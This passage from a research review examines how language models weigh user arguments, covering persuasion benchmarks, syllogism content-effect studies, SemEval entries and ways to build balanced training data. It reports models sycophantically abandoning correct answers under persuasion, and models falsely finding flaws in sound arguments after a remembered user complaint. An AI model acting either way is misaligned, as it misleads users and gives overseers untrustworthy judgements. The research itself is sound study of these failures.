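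Comparing the plausibility of answers can be a useful skill, because a model can often recognize a right answer that it failed to produce. But it doesn't require attention to the argument. A user could argue that the platypus lays eggs because "it's a monotreme" or because "it starts with the same letter as penguin", and a model that compared only the plausibility of the answers would respond to both in the same way. It would also have little basis for judging a user's report of something new, such as that the museum is shut today.

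Arguments may still have made a difference, since the six features in the analysis did not include the quality of the argument. An argument could also have worked by changing the probabilities, if the researchers measured them with the argument in view. Still, the result fits the expected-accuracy calculation. The persuaders received the same instructions, including a note that their answer was right, whether it was right or wrong. If their arguments were about as convincing either way, the best policy was to compare the answers.

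### DuET-PD and Holistic DPO

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger test, DuET-PD, with 1,300 multiple-choice questions on professional subjects and 946 on safety. A model first answers each question. If the answer is right, a simulated user argues for a plausible wrong option, and if it is wrong, the user argues for the right one. The user makes three appeals, and the model answers again after each. The appeals use evidence, logic, endorsements or emotion, or repeat the proposed answer.

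GPT-4o abandoned 51% of its right answers on the knowledge questions, which reduced its accuracy from 55.9% to 27.3%. Averaged over both subjects, appeals with evidence worked better than repetition on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but the gain was about as large for misleading appeals (8.7 points) as for correct ones (7.7). On seven smaller open models, evidence worked slightly less well than repetition for both kinds of appeal. GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the appeals for both sides, so their style probably gave little indication of which were right.

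The researchers then used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B on half of the questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the model replies, which refuted the user when the user was wrong and agreed when the user was right. "Resist" training used only the refutations, and "Holistic" training used both. The table shows the results on the other half of the questions. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the share of all questions the model gets right after the user argues against its first answer.

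| Questions | Training | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | None | 97% | 99% | 63% |
| Knowledge | Resist | 7% | 14% | 43% |
| Knowledge | Holistic | 74% | 89% | 66% |
| Safety | None | 94% | 72% | 24% |
| Safety | Resist | 1% | 1% | 90% |
| Safety | Holistic | 14% | 70% | 84% |

Holistic training raised accuracy after misleading appeals from 4.21% to 76.54% on the safety questions and from 1.25% to 9.93% on the knowledge questions. *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026), a summary by A*STAR, the Singaporean research agency that employs some of the researchers, omits that the larger gain applies only to the safety questions. Some of that gain came from better first answers, which rose from 72% right to 89%.

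The design of the dialogues may explain part of the difference. The user always opposes the model's first answer, so the user is right exactly when the model is wrong. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B got 37% of the knowledge questions right, so a model that always gave way would score 63%. It got 72% of the safety questions right, so never giving way would work better there. The training questions had similar proportions. A model could therefore earn much of the reward by learning to yield on knowledge and stand firm on safety, without weighing any arguments. The Holistic model learned more than this, since it still accepted 70% of corrections on safety. It may have done so because the harmless option is easy to recognize once someone names it.

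The model with Resist training had the highest final accuracy on the safety questions, 90%, while accepting about one correction in a hundred. Its first answers were already right 90% of the time, so a correctness reward would give it little incentive to accept corrections.

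## Whether models can judge an argument apart from its conclusion

Rewards for validity, soundness and evidential weight all need a judge of arguments, which a correctness reward does not. The judge can be a program, a person or another model, and the model in training has to make similar judgements to earn the reward. If the judge passes an argument whenever it believes the conclusion and fails it otherwise, any of these rewards becomes a correctness reward that uses the judge's beliefs as the answer key.

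How much a judge may rely on its opinion of the conclusion depends on the target. The opinion is irrelevant to validity, but it can count against an argument's soundness, though not in its favour. A judge that knows platypuses don't bear live young can reject argument (2) as unsound without finding the false premise, because a sound argument can't have a false conclusion. Knowing that platypuses lay eggs is no reason to call argument (4), about the letter P, sound.

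When a judge assesses evidential weight, its existing opinion of the conclusion should affect the prior odds but not the likelihood ratio. Suppose a judge is 90% sure of a conclusion and hears a worthless argument for it. The argument's likelihood ratio is 1, so the judge should stay at 90%. If the judge sets the ratio at 3 because the conclusion sounds right, it counts its existing belief twice and moves to 96%.

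### Believable and unbelievable syllogisms

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, each of which relates two categories with a word such as "all", "no" or "some". Psychologists test for the content effect by using both valid and invalid syllogisms, some with believable conclusions and some with unbelievable ones. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) gives an example of each of the four combinations.

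| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

Someone who judged only the form would do equally well on all four arguments. Someone swayed by belief would reject the whale argument, which is valid but has an unbelievable conclusion, and accept the rose argument, which is invalid but has a believable one. Psychologists have known since at least 1983 that people make these mistakes, so human labelers could pass the bias on to models trained on their verdicts.

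Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built 1,280 syllogisms from ten sets of nested categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and covered all 64 possible pairs of premise forms. Half the conclusions were true in the real world and half were false. The models judged validity either in one word or after reasoning step by step. The researchers measured the bias as follows:

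content effect = ½ × [(accuracy on valid, believable − accuracy on valid, unbelievable) + (accuracy on invalid, unbelievable − accuracy on invalid, believable)]

A model scores 0 points if belief has no effect on its verdicts and 100 if belief determines them entirely. The table gives the results for three of the models.

| Model and prompt | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Content effect |
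|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one word | 100% | 29% | 81% | 93% | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, step by step | 96% | 71% | 93% | 98% | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, one word | 100% | 61% | 68% | 98% | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | 99% | 93% | 87% | 100% | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, one word | 97% | 61% | 91% | 97% | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, step by step | 99% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 1.7 |

The worst errors came on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Qwen2.5-7B called these arguments invalid 71% of the time when it had to answer in one word. Across the ten models, the content effect ranged from 6.3 to 41.8 points with one-word answers and from −0.6 to 14.7 points with reasoning. A developer who uses a model of this size as a judge should therefore let it reason first, even though one-word verdicts cost less.

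### Validity and plausibility inside the models

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias. Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers just before the model gave its verdict, averaged them separately for the syllogisms it called valid and those it called invalid, and subtracted the invalid average from the valid one. The result is a vector that points from "invalid" towards "valid". They then found a vector from "false" towards "true" by asking the model whether statements such as "All evergreens are pines" were true.

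In the later layers, adding or subtracting the validity vector reversed nearly all of a model's verdicts on validity, and the truth vector did the same for verdicts on truth. The two vectors also pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.48 to 0.64 in the two models that the researchers examined most closely. The similarity between validity and two unrelated distinctions, such as the one between harmful and harmless requests, was between −0.17 and 0.13.

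The overlap affected the models' judgements. In some late layers of nearly every model, adding or subtracting the truth vector reversed most verdicts on validity. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in similarity was associated with a content effect about 5.6 points higher.

To separate the two judgements, the researchers computed the average difference in the model's internal numbers between judging validity and judging truth. They then added 1.5 times this difference to one layer while the model judged syllogisms. The content effect fell from 34.8 to 7.2 points in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21.3 to 4.3 in Qwen3-14B. But Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the intervention mostly spread its mistakes more evenly over believable and unbelievable conclusions. The researchers report that Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%, but they also give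 96.7% for the same model with step-by-step reasoning, so that figure may be a copying error.

The overlap between the vectors can't fully explain the content effect, because step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect without making the vectors any less similar. Bertolazzi and colleagues don't know why the vectors overlap. They conjecture that most valid arguments in training text are also sound, so models rarely see a valid argument with false premises. If so, the bias comes from training text in which validity and truth usually go together, and training on examples where they don't might reduce it.

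### Bias and the habit of saying no

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models, including some much larger ones, on 160 syllogisms. They wrote 40 by hand and made three variants of each: one with the categories replaced by nonsense words such as "blargs", one with the order of the premises switched, and one with both changes. Each model judged every syllogism under four prompts and three settings for randomness. The researchers measured bias as accuracy on syllogisms where logic and belief agree minus accuracy on those where they conflict.

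Four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6, were at least 99% accurate and had a bias under 2 points. The average bias across all models was 10.8 points, and the highest was 46.9, for Llama 3.2 3B. Less accurate models tended to be more biased, but the least accurate, Llama 3.2 1B, had a bias of 20.8 points, less than half that of Llama 3.2 3B. Two models had a negative bias.

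Much of this spread may have nothing to do with belief. The researchers counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so every valid syllogism with a nonsense conclusion went into the group where logic and belief conflict. Their published totals imply that only 18 of the 160 syllogisms are valid and believable, while 58 are valid and unbelievable, 20 are invalid and believable, and 64 are invalid and unbelievable. A program that always answered "invalid" would get 64 of 82 right where logic and belief agree and 20 of 78 where they conflict, which is a bias of 52 points.

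| Model | Accuracy | Valid syllogisms accepted | Measured bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 99.1% | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 91.6% | +7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 46.7% | +31.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 16.2% | +46.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.9% | 41.9% | +20.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | 93.1% | −13.7 |
| Always "invalid" | 52.5% | 0% | +52.4 |

Llama 3.2 3B came close to always answering "invalid". It accepted about 16% of the valid syllogisms and 2% of the invalid ones, and a model that accepted arguments at those rates regardless of belief would have a bias of about 43 points. Gemma 3 27B accepted too many arguments, which explains its negative score. Bertolazzi and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it compares believable and unbelievable conclusions separately for valid and invalid arguments, so a program that always answers "invalid" scores zero.

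This objection doesn't apply to the near-perfect results of the best models, because a model that gets almost everything right can't have much of either habit. Some models available in 2025 could therefore judge simple syllogisms almost without regard to their content.

### SemEval-2026 Task 11

SemEval is an annual series of competitions in language processing, and Task 11 of its 2026 edition was about the content effect. Entrants built systems to judge whether syllogisms were valid, in English or in several languages, and in some subtasks the organizers mixed in irrelevant premises. They released 960 labelled syllogisms for the main subtask, split almost evenly: 240 valid and believable, 240 valid and unbelievable, 234 invalid and believable, and 246 invalid and unbelievable. They ranked the entries in that subtask by a combined score:

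score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry with an accuracy of 95.29% and a content effect of 3.21. The score is accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + content effect), so the entry scored 95.29 / 2.44, or about 39, and ranked 19th of 35. With no content effect, the same accuracy would have scored 95.29.

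Kartáč and colleagues argue that the score penalizes models for chance differences. The test set for this subtask had 191 syllogisms, about 48 of each kind, so even an unbiased model will usually do slightly better on one kind than another. They calculate that an unbiased model with 98% accuracy would have a measured content effect of about 2.3 on average, which lowers its score to about 45. Only four of the competition's entries had a significantly larger content effect than simulated unbiased models. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which systems are least biased.

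The task's content effect also depends on more than content. It averages four accuracy gaps, two between believable and unbelievable conclusions and two between valid and invalid arguments. A model that called every syllogism invalid would have a content effect of 50, even though believability played no part in its verdicts.

Many entrants dealt with the bias by hiding the content. Kartáč and colleagues used the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3 4B to translate each sentence into logic separately, then used an automated prover to test whether the conclusion followed. On 500 practice syllogisms, this pipeline reached 95.8% accuracy with a content effect of 2.3. When the same model judged the syllogisms directly, its accuracy was 84.2% and its content effect was 14.7. It did worse still when the researchers gave it the logical formulas and asked it, instead of the prover, to judge whether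 the conclusion followed, with 79.2% accuracy and a content effect of 20.2.

*ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) also reduces a syllogism to its abstract structure before judging it, which it describes as a competitive alternative to heavy fine-tuning. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) instead trains small models on a mixture of ordinary and logical language, and reports lower bias and a best "content score" of 27.80%.

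In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) had five combinations of model and prompt vote on each syllogism, and used a solver to decide only when the vote was three to two, which happened for 76 of 960 syllogisms. The solver overruled the majority 30 times, 19 of them correctly. In tests on the released data, the solver raised the average score from 39.1 to 41.9, but scores varied by five or six points from one part of the data to another, so the gain could be due to chance.

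Using the solver for every syllogism gave only 74.7% accuracy. It accepted only about half of the valid arguments, because mistranslating a premise usually makes a valid argument invalid but leaves an invalid one invalid. For example, a model translated "All penguins belong to the class of birds" as a statement about a category called "class of birds", so the solver rejected a valid argument that some birds are fish. All 11 of the solver's wrong decisions in the close votes rejected valid arguments, eight of which had unbelievable content. Believability doesn't affect the solver itself, and 11 cases are too few to tell whether the model that translates for it makes more mistakes on absurd sentences.

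### Fallacies and the quality of everyday arguments

Logicians have a procedure for deciding whether a syllogism is valid, but no such procedure exists for most arguments in conversation. Researchers have tested models on conversational arguments less directly.

*Truth or Sophistry?* introduces LoFa, a benchmark of 1,952 factual questions and about 19,500 arguments for wrong answers. Each argument uses one of ten fallacies, such as attacking a person instead of their claim. A model is tested on a question only if it answers correctly and keeps its answer when shown the false claim without an argument. It then sees up to three fallacious arguments and counts as resisting them if it never adopts the wrong answer.

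DeepSeek-V3 resisted fallacious arguments in about 89% of cases, GPT-4 in 84% and Llama-3.1-8B in about 60%. The type of fallacy mattered as much as the model. Llama-3.1-405B resisted circular reasoning 93% of the time, but equivocation, which uses one word in two senses, only 29% of the time. On one set of questions, GPT-4 resisted appeals to authority only 39% of the time. Reasoning step by step raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points, but slightly lowered its resistance to appeals to authority. The researchers queried the closed models in mid-2025, and newer models may do better.

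Every argument in LoFa supports a false claim, so a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish a model that notices fallacies from one that ignores arguments. The researchers also gave invented facts to the language models that wrote the arguments, so a model that changed its mind may have believed a false premise rather than missed a bad inference. Developers would need a different remedy for each problem.

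*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 46 tasks from 33 earlier datasets. Nine of the tasks concern the quality of arguments, such as rating an essay's argument or choosing the better of two. The benchmark scores models by macro F1, which accounts for misses and false alarms on each label and averages the results across labels, with 1 as a perfect score. GPT-4.1 did best of 11 models on quality, scoring 0.477 after seeing four examples. It scored 0.560 to 0.664 on finding premises and conclusions, identifying a speaker's stance, and recognizing patterns of reasoning. Greater model size improved scores on quality less than on most other skills, and Ajjour and colleagues conclude that judging quality seems to be the hardest skill for language models.

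Models did much better when the flaw was specific. With no special training, GPT-4.1 scored 0.867 at spotting personal attacks. Developers may therefore get more reliable verdicts by asking a judge model about one flaw at a time than by asking how good an argument is overall.

A high score on ArgBench wouldn't show that a model rates arguments apart from their conclusions. Many of the topics are policy questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. These have no answer key, so they can't be used to test whether a model's ratings of quality depend on the conclusion being correct. The labels come from people, who may rate arguments higher when they agree with the conclusions. A model could match those labels partly by sharing the raters' opinions.

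### The same argument judged in a different mood

A model judging an argument can also be swayed by what it thinks the user wants. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested this with Anthropic's Claude models, which can write notes to themselves for later sessions. In one condition, a user complained that uncritical feedback had let errors through and caused a setback, such as a failed exam, and the model wrote a note about this. In a new session with the note loaded, the model gave feedback on arguments, including 40 that the researchers classed as sound.

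The five models asserted flaws in at most 4% of the sound arguments when there was no note. With a note, the rate rose to 64.5% for Sonnet 5, 60.5% for Opus 4.7, 53.9% for Fable 5 and 45.8% for Opus 4.8. The arguments were the same both times, so the note must have caused the difference.

Some models missed more fallacies when the user's note instead asked for kindness after a painful event. Of 296 arguments labelled fallacious, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21.0% without the note and 26.2% with it, while Fable 5 missed 18.7% and 24.2%. These shifts are much smaller than those for sound arguments, perhaps because the models already missed about a fifth of the fallacies without the note. Sonnet 4.6 scored all the feedback, including its own, so the rates depend on how it interpreted that feedback.

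The low rates without a note are encouraging because they mean that recent models seldom invent flaws unprompted. But sound arguments, in the strict sense, always have true conclusions, so a model that approved every argument whose conclusion it believed would also have passed this test.

The notes matter more for training than the low baseline does. A developer might use a model as a judge and instruct it to be rigorous so that it doesn't reward sycophancy. If that instruction has the same effect as the notes, the judge will reject good arguments as well as bad ones, and the model being trained will learn that users are rarely right.

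### Arguments in conversation

In most of these tests, the model reads an argument it has no part in, whereas in conversation the argument disputes something the model has just said, and the person who made it is waiting for a reply.

In September 2025, Kim and Khashabi reported that models judged two conflicting arguments better when they saw them side by side than when one came as a user's rebuttal of the model's own answer. More detailed rebuttals also persuaded the models more, whether or not the reasoning was right.

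A model that gives in to a bad rebuttal may therefore be able to see what is wrong with it. A developer could use this ability by showing both arguments together, outside the conversation, to a separate copy of the model and basing the reward on that copy's verdict. The model in training would then learn to respond to users in line with the judgments it makes when it isn't part of the dispute. This method is limited by the copy's skill at judging arguments, including any preference it has for more detailed ones.

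If the training target is evidential weight, some preference for detail is reasonable, because people who are right can often say more in support of their view. But detail carries no evidential weight if a language model can supply it equally easily for either side. In tests by Tan and colleagues, citing evidence helped misleading appeals to GPT-4o about as much as correct ones.

A persuader can learn to exploit such preferences. *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (August 2026) is about models that give up correct answers when a persuader has learned how to change their minds. Arguments selected because they persuade carry little evidential weight, however convincing they seem, so a judge has to check them for errors instead of asking whether they sound right.

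### From syllogisms to dialogue

Stronger models tend to do better on both syllogisms and dialogue, but this may only reflect general ability. Llama-3.1-8B scored 64% on the syllogisms of Poddar and colleagues, had the lowest resistance to fallacies in LoFa, and gave up nearly all its right answers when Tan and colleagues had a simulated user argue against them. DeepSeek-V3 resisted fallacies best in LoFa, and its successor V3.1 judged 96% of the syllogisms correctly. Across 12 models, Poddar and colleagues also found a rank correlation of 0.83 between accuracy on syllogisms and ranking on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies. If syllogism scores track a model's general standing this closely, they will also correlate with success at many other tasks.

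There are also reasons to expect that skill on syllogism tests won't carry over to conversations with users. The instructions in a syllogism test tell the model to judge whether the conclusion follows. A user who argues that all mammals walk and whales are mammals, so whales walk, wants the model to believe the conclusion. The model then has to notice that the first premise is false, which takes knowledge of zoology, and say so to someone who disagrees. A model that judges validity perfectly could still yield to the user if it treats validity as a reason to accept the conclusion.

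The test also doesn't show how a model's own position affects its judgment. The model has taken no position on whether blargs are zimons, but in a dialogue it has already given an answer, and training may have taught it to defend its answers or to drop them. For example, the "Resist" training of Tan and colleagues included no logic exercises, yet it nearly stopped Llama-3.1-8B from accepting corrections on safety questions.

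The Claude models in *The Memory Trap* are the clearest example of why testing a model in isolation can mislead. Without notes, they almost never found fault with a sound argument, so a developer who tested them only that way would have judged them safe to use. When they remembered one complaint from a user, four of the five rejected nearly half or more of the same arguments.

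## Training data in which good arguments and true conclusions come apart

A developer who has chosen a target and found a judge still needs arguments to train on. The table shows scores for the four platypus arguments under all four rewards. As before, the hearer doesn't know whether the platypus is one of the mammals that lay eggs. The first number in each cell is the reward for accepting the conclusion, and the second is the reward for refusing it.

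| Argument | Validity | Soundness | Evidential weight | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Monotremes lay eggs | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| (2) All mammals bear live young | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| (3) Over 99% of mammal species bear live young | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| (4) Same first letter as "penguin" | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |

Every reward favors accepting (1). The soundness reward favors accepting only that argument, while validity also favors accepting (2), evidential weight (3) and correctness (4). If a dataset has no arguments like (3), rewards for soundness and evidential weight will train a model identically. If it has none like (4), rewards for soundness and correctness will train a model identically. The validity column uses the acceptance rule. Under the coherence rule, a model would get the same reward for rejecting (2) and giving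 up its first premise as for accepting it.

The bottom row shows why rewarding only acceptance or refusal is crude. A model earns the soundness reward for refusing (4) even if it still believes that platypuses bear live young, and it earns the correctness reward for being fooled by the argument's appeal to the letter P.

### Replies that separate the argument from the conclusion

A better dataset would score the model's assessment of the argument separately from its belief about the conclusion. The table gives a preferred reply and two worse replies to each good argument for a false conclusion and each bad argument for a true one.

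| Argument | Preferred reply | Too much credit | Too little credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2) | "That would follow if all mammals bore live young, but some lay eggs." | "You're right, it must bear live young." | "That doesn't follow." |
| (3) | "That is a good reason, and I now think it more likely that it bears live young." | "That settles it." | "That isn't proof, so it makes no difference." |
| (4) | "You are right that it lays eggs, but this is not why. It's a monotreme." | "Good point, I'll change my answer." | "The spelling is irrelevant, so you must be wrong." |

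In DPO, the developer would pair the preferred reply with each of the worse ones. If the only bad examples were the "too much credit" replies, the model would learn to belittle arguments, a form of overcorrection. In the "Holistic" training of Tan and colleagues, the model either refutes the user or agrees, so the training includes no replies that accept the user's answer but reject the reason.

The best reply also depends on what the model knows. The preferred reply to (4) suits a model that can recall that the platypus is a monotreme. The hearer in the first table can't recall this, so it should reply that the spelling is no reason to accept the conclusion and that it still doesn't know. The preferred reply to (3) suits that hearer, but a model that knows about monotremes should reply that the statistic is true but doesn't apply here. So before choosing which reply to reward, the developer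 has to find out what the model believes by asking it each question several times without any argument.

### Balancing the cases

Suppose a developer trains models on 1,000 arguments, rewarding them for accepting good arguments and refusing bad ones. One model judges each argument on its merits. Another ignores the reasoning and accepts an argument only if it recalls that the conclusion is true.

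| | Mostly on the diagonal | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Good arguments for true conclusions | 475 | 250 |
| Bad arguments for false conclusions | 475 | 250 |
| Good arguments for false conclusions | 25 | 250 |
| Bad arguments for true conclusions | 25 | 250 |
| Reward for judging the argument | 100% | 100% |
| Reward for going by the truth | 95% | 50% |

In the first dataset, judging an argument by whether its conclusion is true gives the wrong answer on only 50 items, so training does little to discourage it. If 5% of the labels are wrong by accident, there are 50 wrong labels too. In the balanced dataset, judging by the conclusion's truth does no better than chance, and neither does accepting every argument.

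Soundness can't be fully balanced against truth, because no sound argument has a false conclusion. The developer can make half of the arguments for true conclusions sound and half unsound. If a fraction f of the items have false conclusions, a model that judges soundness only by whether the conclusion is true will be right on all of those and on half of the rest, so it earns (1 + f)/2 of the reward. This is 67% when f is a third and 60% when f is a fifth. Reducing f to zero would lower this to 50%, but the model would then learn that users' conclusions are always true, which would encourage sycophancy.

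Balancing true and false conclusions also conflicts with training on evidential weight. If a conclusion starts at even odds and an argument for it has a likelihood ratio of 9, the conclusion is true nine times in ten. A dataset in which only half of such conclusions were true would have the wrong labels. The alternative is to use questions whose answers the model can't know, so that it can't judge an argument by whether its conclusion is true.

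### Arguments built to be valid or invalid

If a program constructs an argument, we can know in advance whether the argument is valid. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator of this kind, built to test models rather than train them. The program first picks a conclusion, such as "c", and one of seven valid forms of argument that can support it, such as "b or c; not b; so c". For a longer argument, it turns one of the premises into a conclusion that needs its own support, and repeats this until it has used the required number of forms.

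The program then replaces the letters with sentences from a collection of over a million general statements. One example has these premises: either relics are artifacts or dogs can bark; if relics are artifacts, then fertilizers contain phosphorus; and if dogs can bark, then fertilizers contain phosphorus. The model has to judge from these premises alone whether "Fertilizers contain phosphorus" is true, false or uncertain. The program combines sentences at random, so the statements it produces are usually false. Chen and colleagues intend this, so that knowledge of the world doesn't help the model.

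The labels are more reliable than a model's verdicts would be. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model that Chen and colleagues tested. It answered 88.8% of items correctly, compared with 73.0% for a small group of people. A developer who used GPT-5.5 as the judge would mislabel about one item in nine.

A developer would need to change the generator before using it to train models on users' arguments. It produces "uncertain" items by asking about a sentence on the same topic that appears nowhere in the argument. A model could spot many of these items by checking whether the sentence occurs in the premises, without doing any logic. The generator also produces no fallacies such as "if a then b; b; so a", which are the invalid arguments users are more likely to offer. And because the model is told to assume the premises in every item, training on such items alone might teach it not to question them.

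*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program used to generate training data for the competition on syllogisms and the content effect. The program covers all 256 traditional forms of syllogism. It makes believable syllogisms from chains of nested categories, such as car, vehicle and artifact, unbelievable ones from unrelated nouns, and others from meaningless symbols. For the main English task, it expanded the organizers' 960 syllogisms to 23,524, with equal numbers of valid and invalid ones and of believable and unbelievable ones.

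Shaikh and colleagues trained classifiers, which are small models that label text instead of writing it, and changed the training in three ways:

- *Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO).* Ordinary training minimizes the average error, so a model can do well overall while failing on one kind of argument. Group DRO sorts the examples into groups, here by validity and believability with two more for symbols, and gives more weight to whichever groups the model does worst on. After each step it multiplies a group's weight by exp(ηL), where L is the group's current error and η sets the speed, then rescales the weights to sum to one.
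- *A bias penalty.* This charges the model for differences in its average confidence between the groups.
- *A consistency penalty.* This charges it for judging "All A are B" differently from a wordier version, such as "If something is A, then it is B".

On plain English syllogisms, every version of the system was 100% accurate with no content effect, including the version trained without any of the three changes. The synthetic data, or the model's earlier training on similar tasks, was therefore enough to produce this result. In a harder English task with irrelevant premises, the basic version scored 98.95% with a content effect of 2.13. Adding group DRO and the bias penalty gave worse results, 97.89% and 4.26, but the difference was only about four mistakes instead of two. Also adding the consistency penalty and using a larger model produced another perfect score.

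The changes made a clearer difference across 12 languages, where the basic version was 91.15% accurate with a content effect of 8.29. Adding the bias penalty and sentences from HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words, raised accuracy to 100% and removed the content effect. With both 12 languages and irrelevant premises, the official entry reached only 89.06%. These results show that a balanced synthetic dataset can teach a small model to ignore believability in syllogisms, but the models weren't answering a user or being asked to change their minds.

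### Arguments with controlled premises

Labeling arguments for soundness also requires knowing which premises are true. BeliefBank, an earlier dataset that Chen and colleagues contrast with their own, takes its labels from real-world facts linked by simple rules such as "if it is an X, then it is a Y". It is used to check whether a model's answers are consistent with those facts and rules. A developer could combine a list of facts like this with a generator of valid arguments. An argument with premises only from the list would be sound, and replacing one of them with a false premise would make it unsound.

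The swap has to produce true conclusions as well as false ones. Argument (2) has one false premise and a false conclusion. "All birds lay eggs, and the platypus is a bird, so it lays eggs" also has one false premise, but its conclusion is true. A developer who made only arguments like (2) could not tell a reward for soundness from a reward for reaching true conclusions.

Real arguments have many more premises, some of them unstated. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite arguments as explicit lists of premises and a conclusion. Its 1,520 synthetic arguments average 333 words, and their reconstructions contain about nine premises each, about 38% of which are unstated in the original. A developer would have to check every premise against the list of facts, and the label could change with the reconstruction, because one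 reconstruction might add a false premise while another adds only true ones.

### Worlds with known probabilities

Evidential weight is hardest to label in ordinary text, because nobody knows how often people offer a given argument for false claims. In a simulated world, the developer sets the probabilities and can calculate the correct update.

Qiu et al. (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models this way on a task of recommending flights. In each of five rounds, an assistant sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, recommends one, and then learns which one the user chose. The user's preference on each feature has one of five levels, from strong dislike to strong liking, so there are at most 625 possible sets of preferences. A program starts with a probability for each set, updates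 the probabilities by Bayes' theorem after every choice, and recommends the flight that is best given those probabilities. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, language models without this training often use simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

The experiment trained one model to imitate the program's recommendations, including those that turned out wrong, and another on the user's actual choices. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined both versions of Gemma-2 9B. In new cases, the model trained on the program's recommendations matched them 84% of the time, while the model trained on the users' choices matched them 69% of the time. Random guessing would match them a third of the time.

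Some of this gap is expected, because only the first model was trained to match the program. But the models' errors also differed. When the first model departed from the program's best choice, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%. For the second model, the figures were 48% and 26%. The first model's uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the program's (0.61 against 0.30).

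Rewarding correct answers partly rewards luck. The luck should average out over many cases, but in this experiment it hadn't by the end of training. The model learned more from the same task when the labels reflected the evidence available at the time, even if the answer turned out wrong.

Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, train models with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. In one of their puzzles, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the model has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it. The cylinder is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4, so the model should lift another cup before answering. If it guesses cup 4 instead, a reward for correct answers would be 1 or 0, depending on luck. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs, calculates the exact probabilities at each step and scores the model's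 next action against them. Lifting either remaining cup scores about 0, and naming cup 4 scores about −7, wherever the cylinder is.

The researchers trained three models that can read images and tested each on three sets of tasks. The new method raised accuracy in all nine combinations, by 17.1 points on average. Two methods that rewarded only correct final answers lowered it by 1.0 and 5.1 points. A fourth method raised it by 7.9 points by adding a language model as a judge, which could see the hidden answer and scored the trained model's stated beliefs. Such a judge gives a lucky guess full credit and marks down "cup 2 or cup 4", the belief that the evidence supports. A person who labels arguments while looking at an answer key may make the same mistake with argument (3).

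The trained models improved because they waited for more evidence before answering. Given the same evidence, their answers were no more accurate than before. In a test with one of the models, rewarding only the accuracy of its stated beliefs didn't help either. Its accuracy was 24.6% on the familiar puzzles, compared with 24.5% without training, and it fell on the other two sets. A developer who rewards a model for stating the right probability after an argument should therefore check whether the model's answers follow the probabilities it states.

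Neither experiment includes a user who argues. The flight user only chooses flights, and the evidence in the puzzles is what the model sees. A developer could add testimony. Suppose a user claims to know where the cylinder is before the model has lifted any cups, and the simulator makes such users name the right cup 70% of the time and each wrong cup 10% of the time. When a user names cup 2, the likelihood ratio is 7, so the probability that the cylinder is there rises from 25% to 70%. In the 30% of cases where the user is wrong, the model has been given a good reason for a false conclusion, and the label is still exact. Doing this with reasons in ordinary language is harder, because someone has to decide how often simulated users would offer each reason.

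### Labels from the model's own estimates

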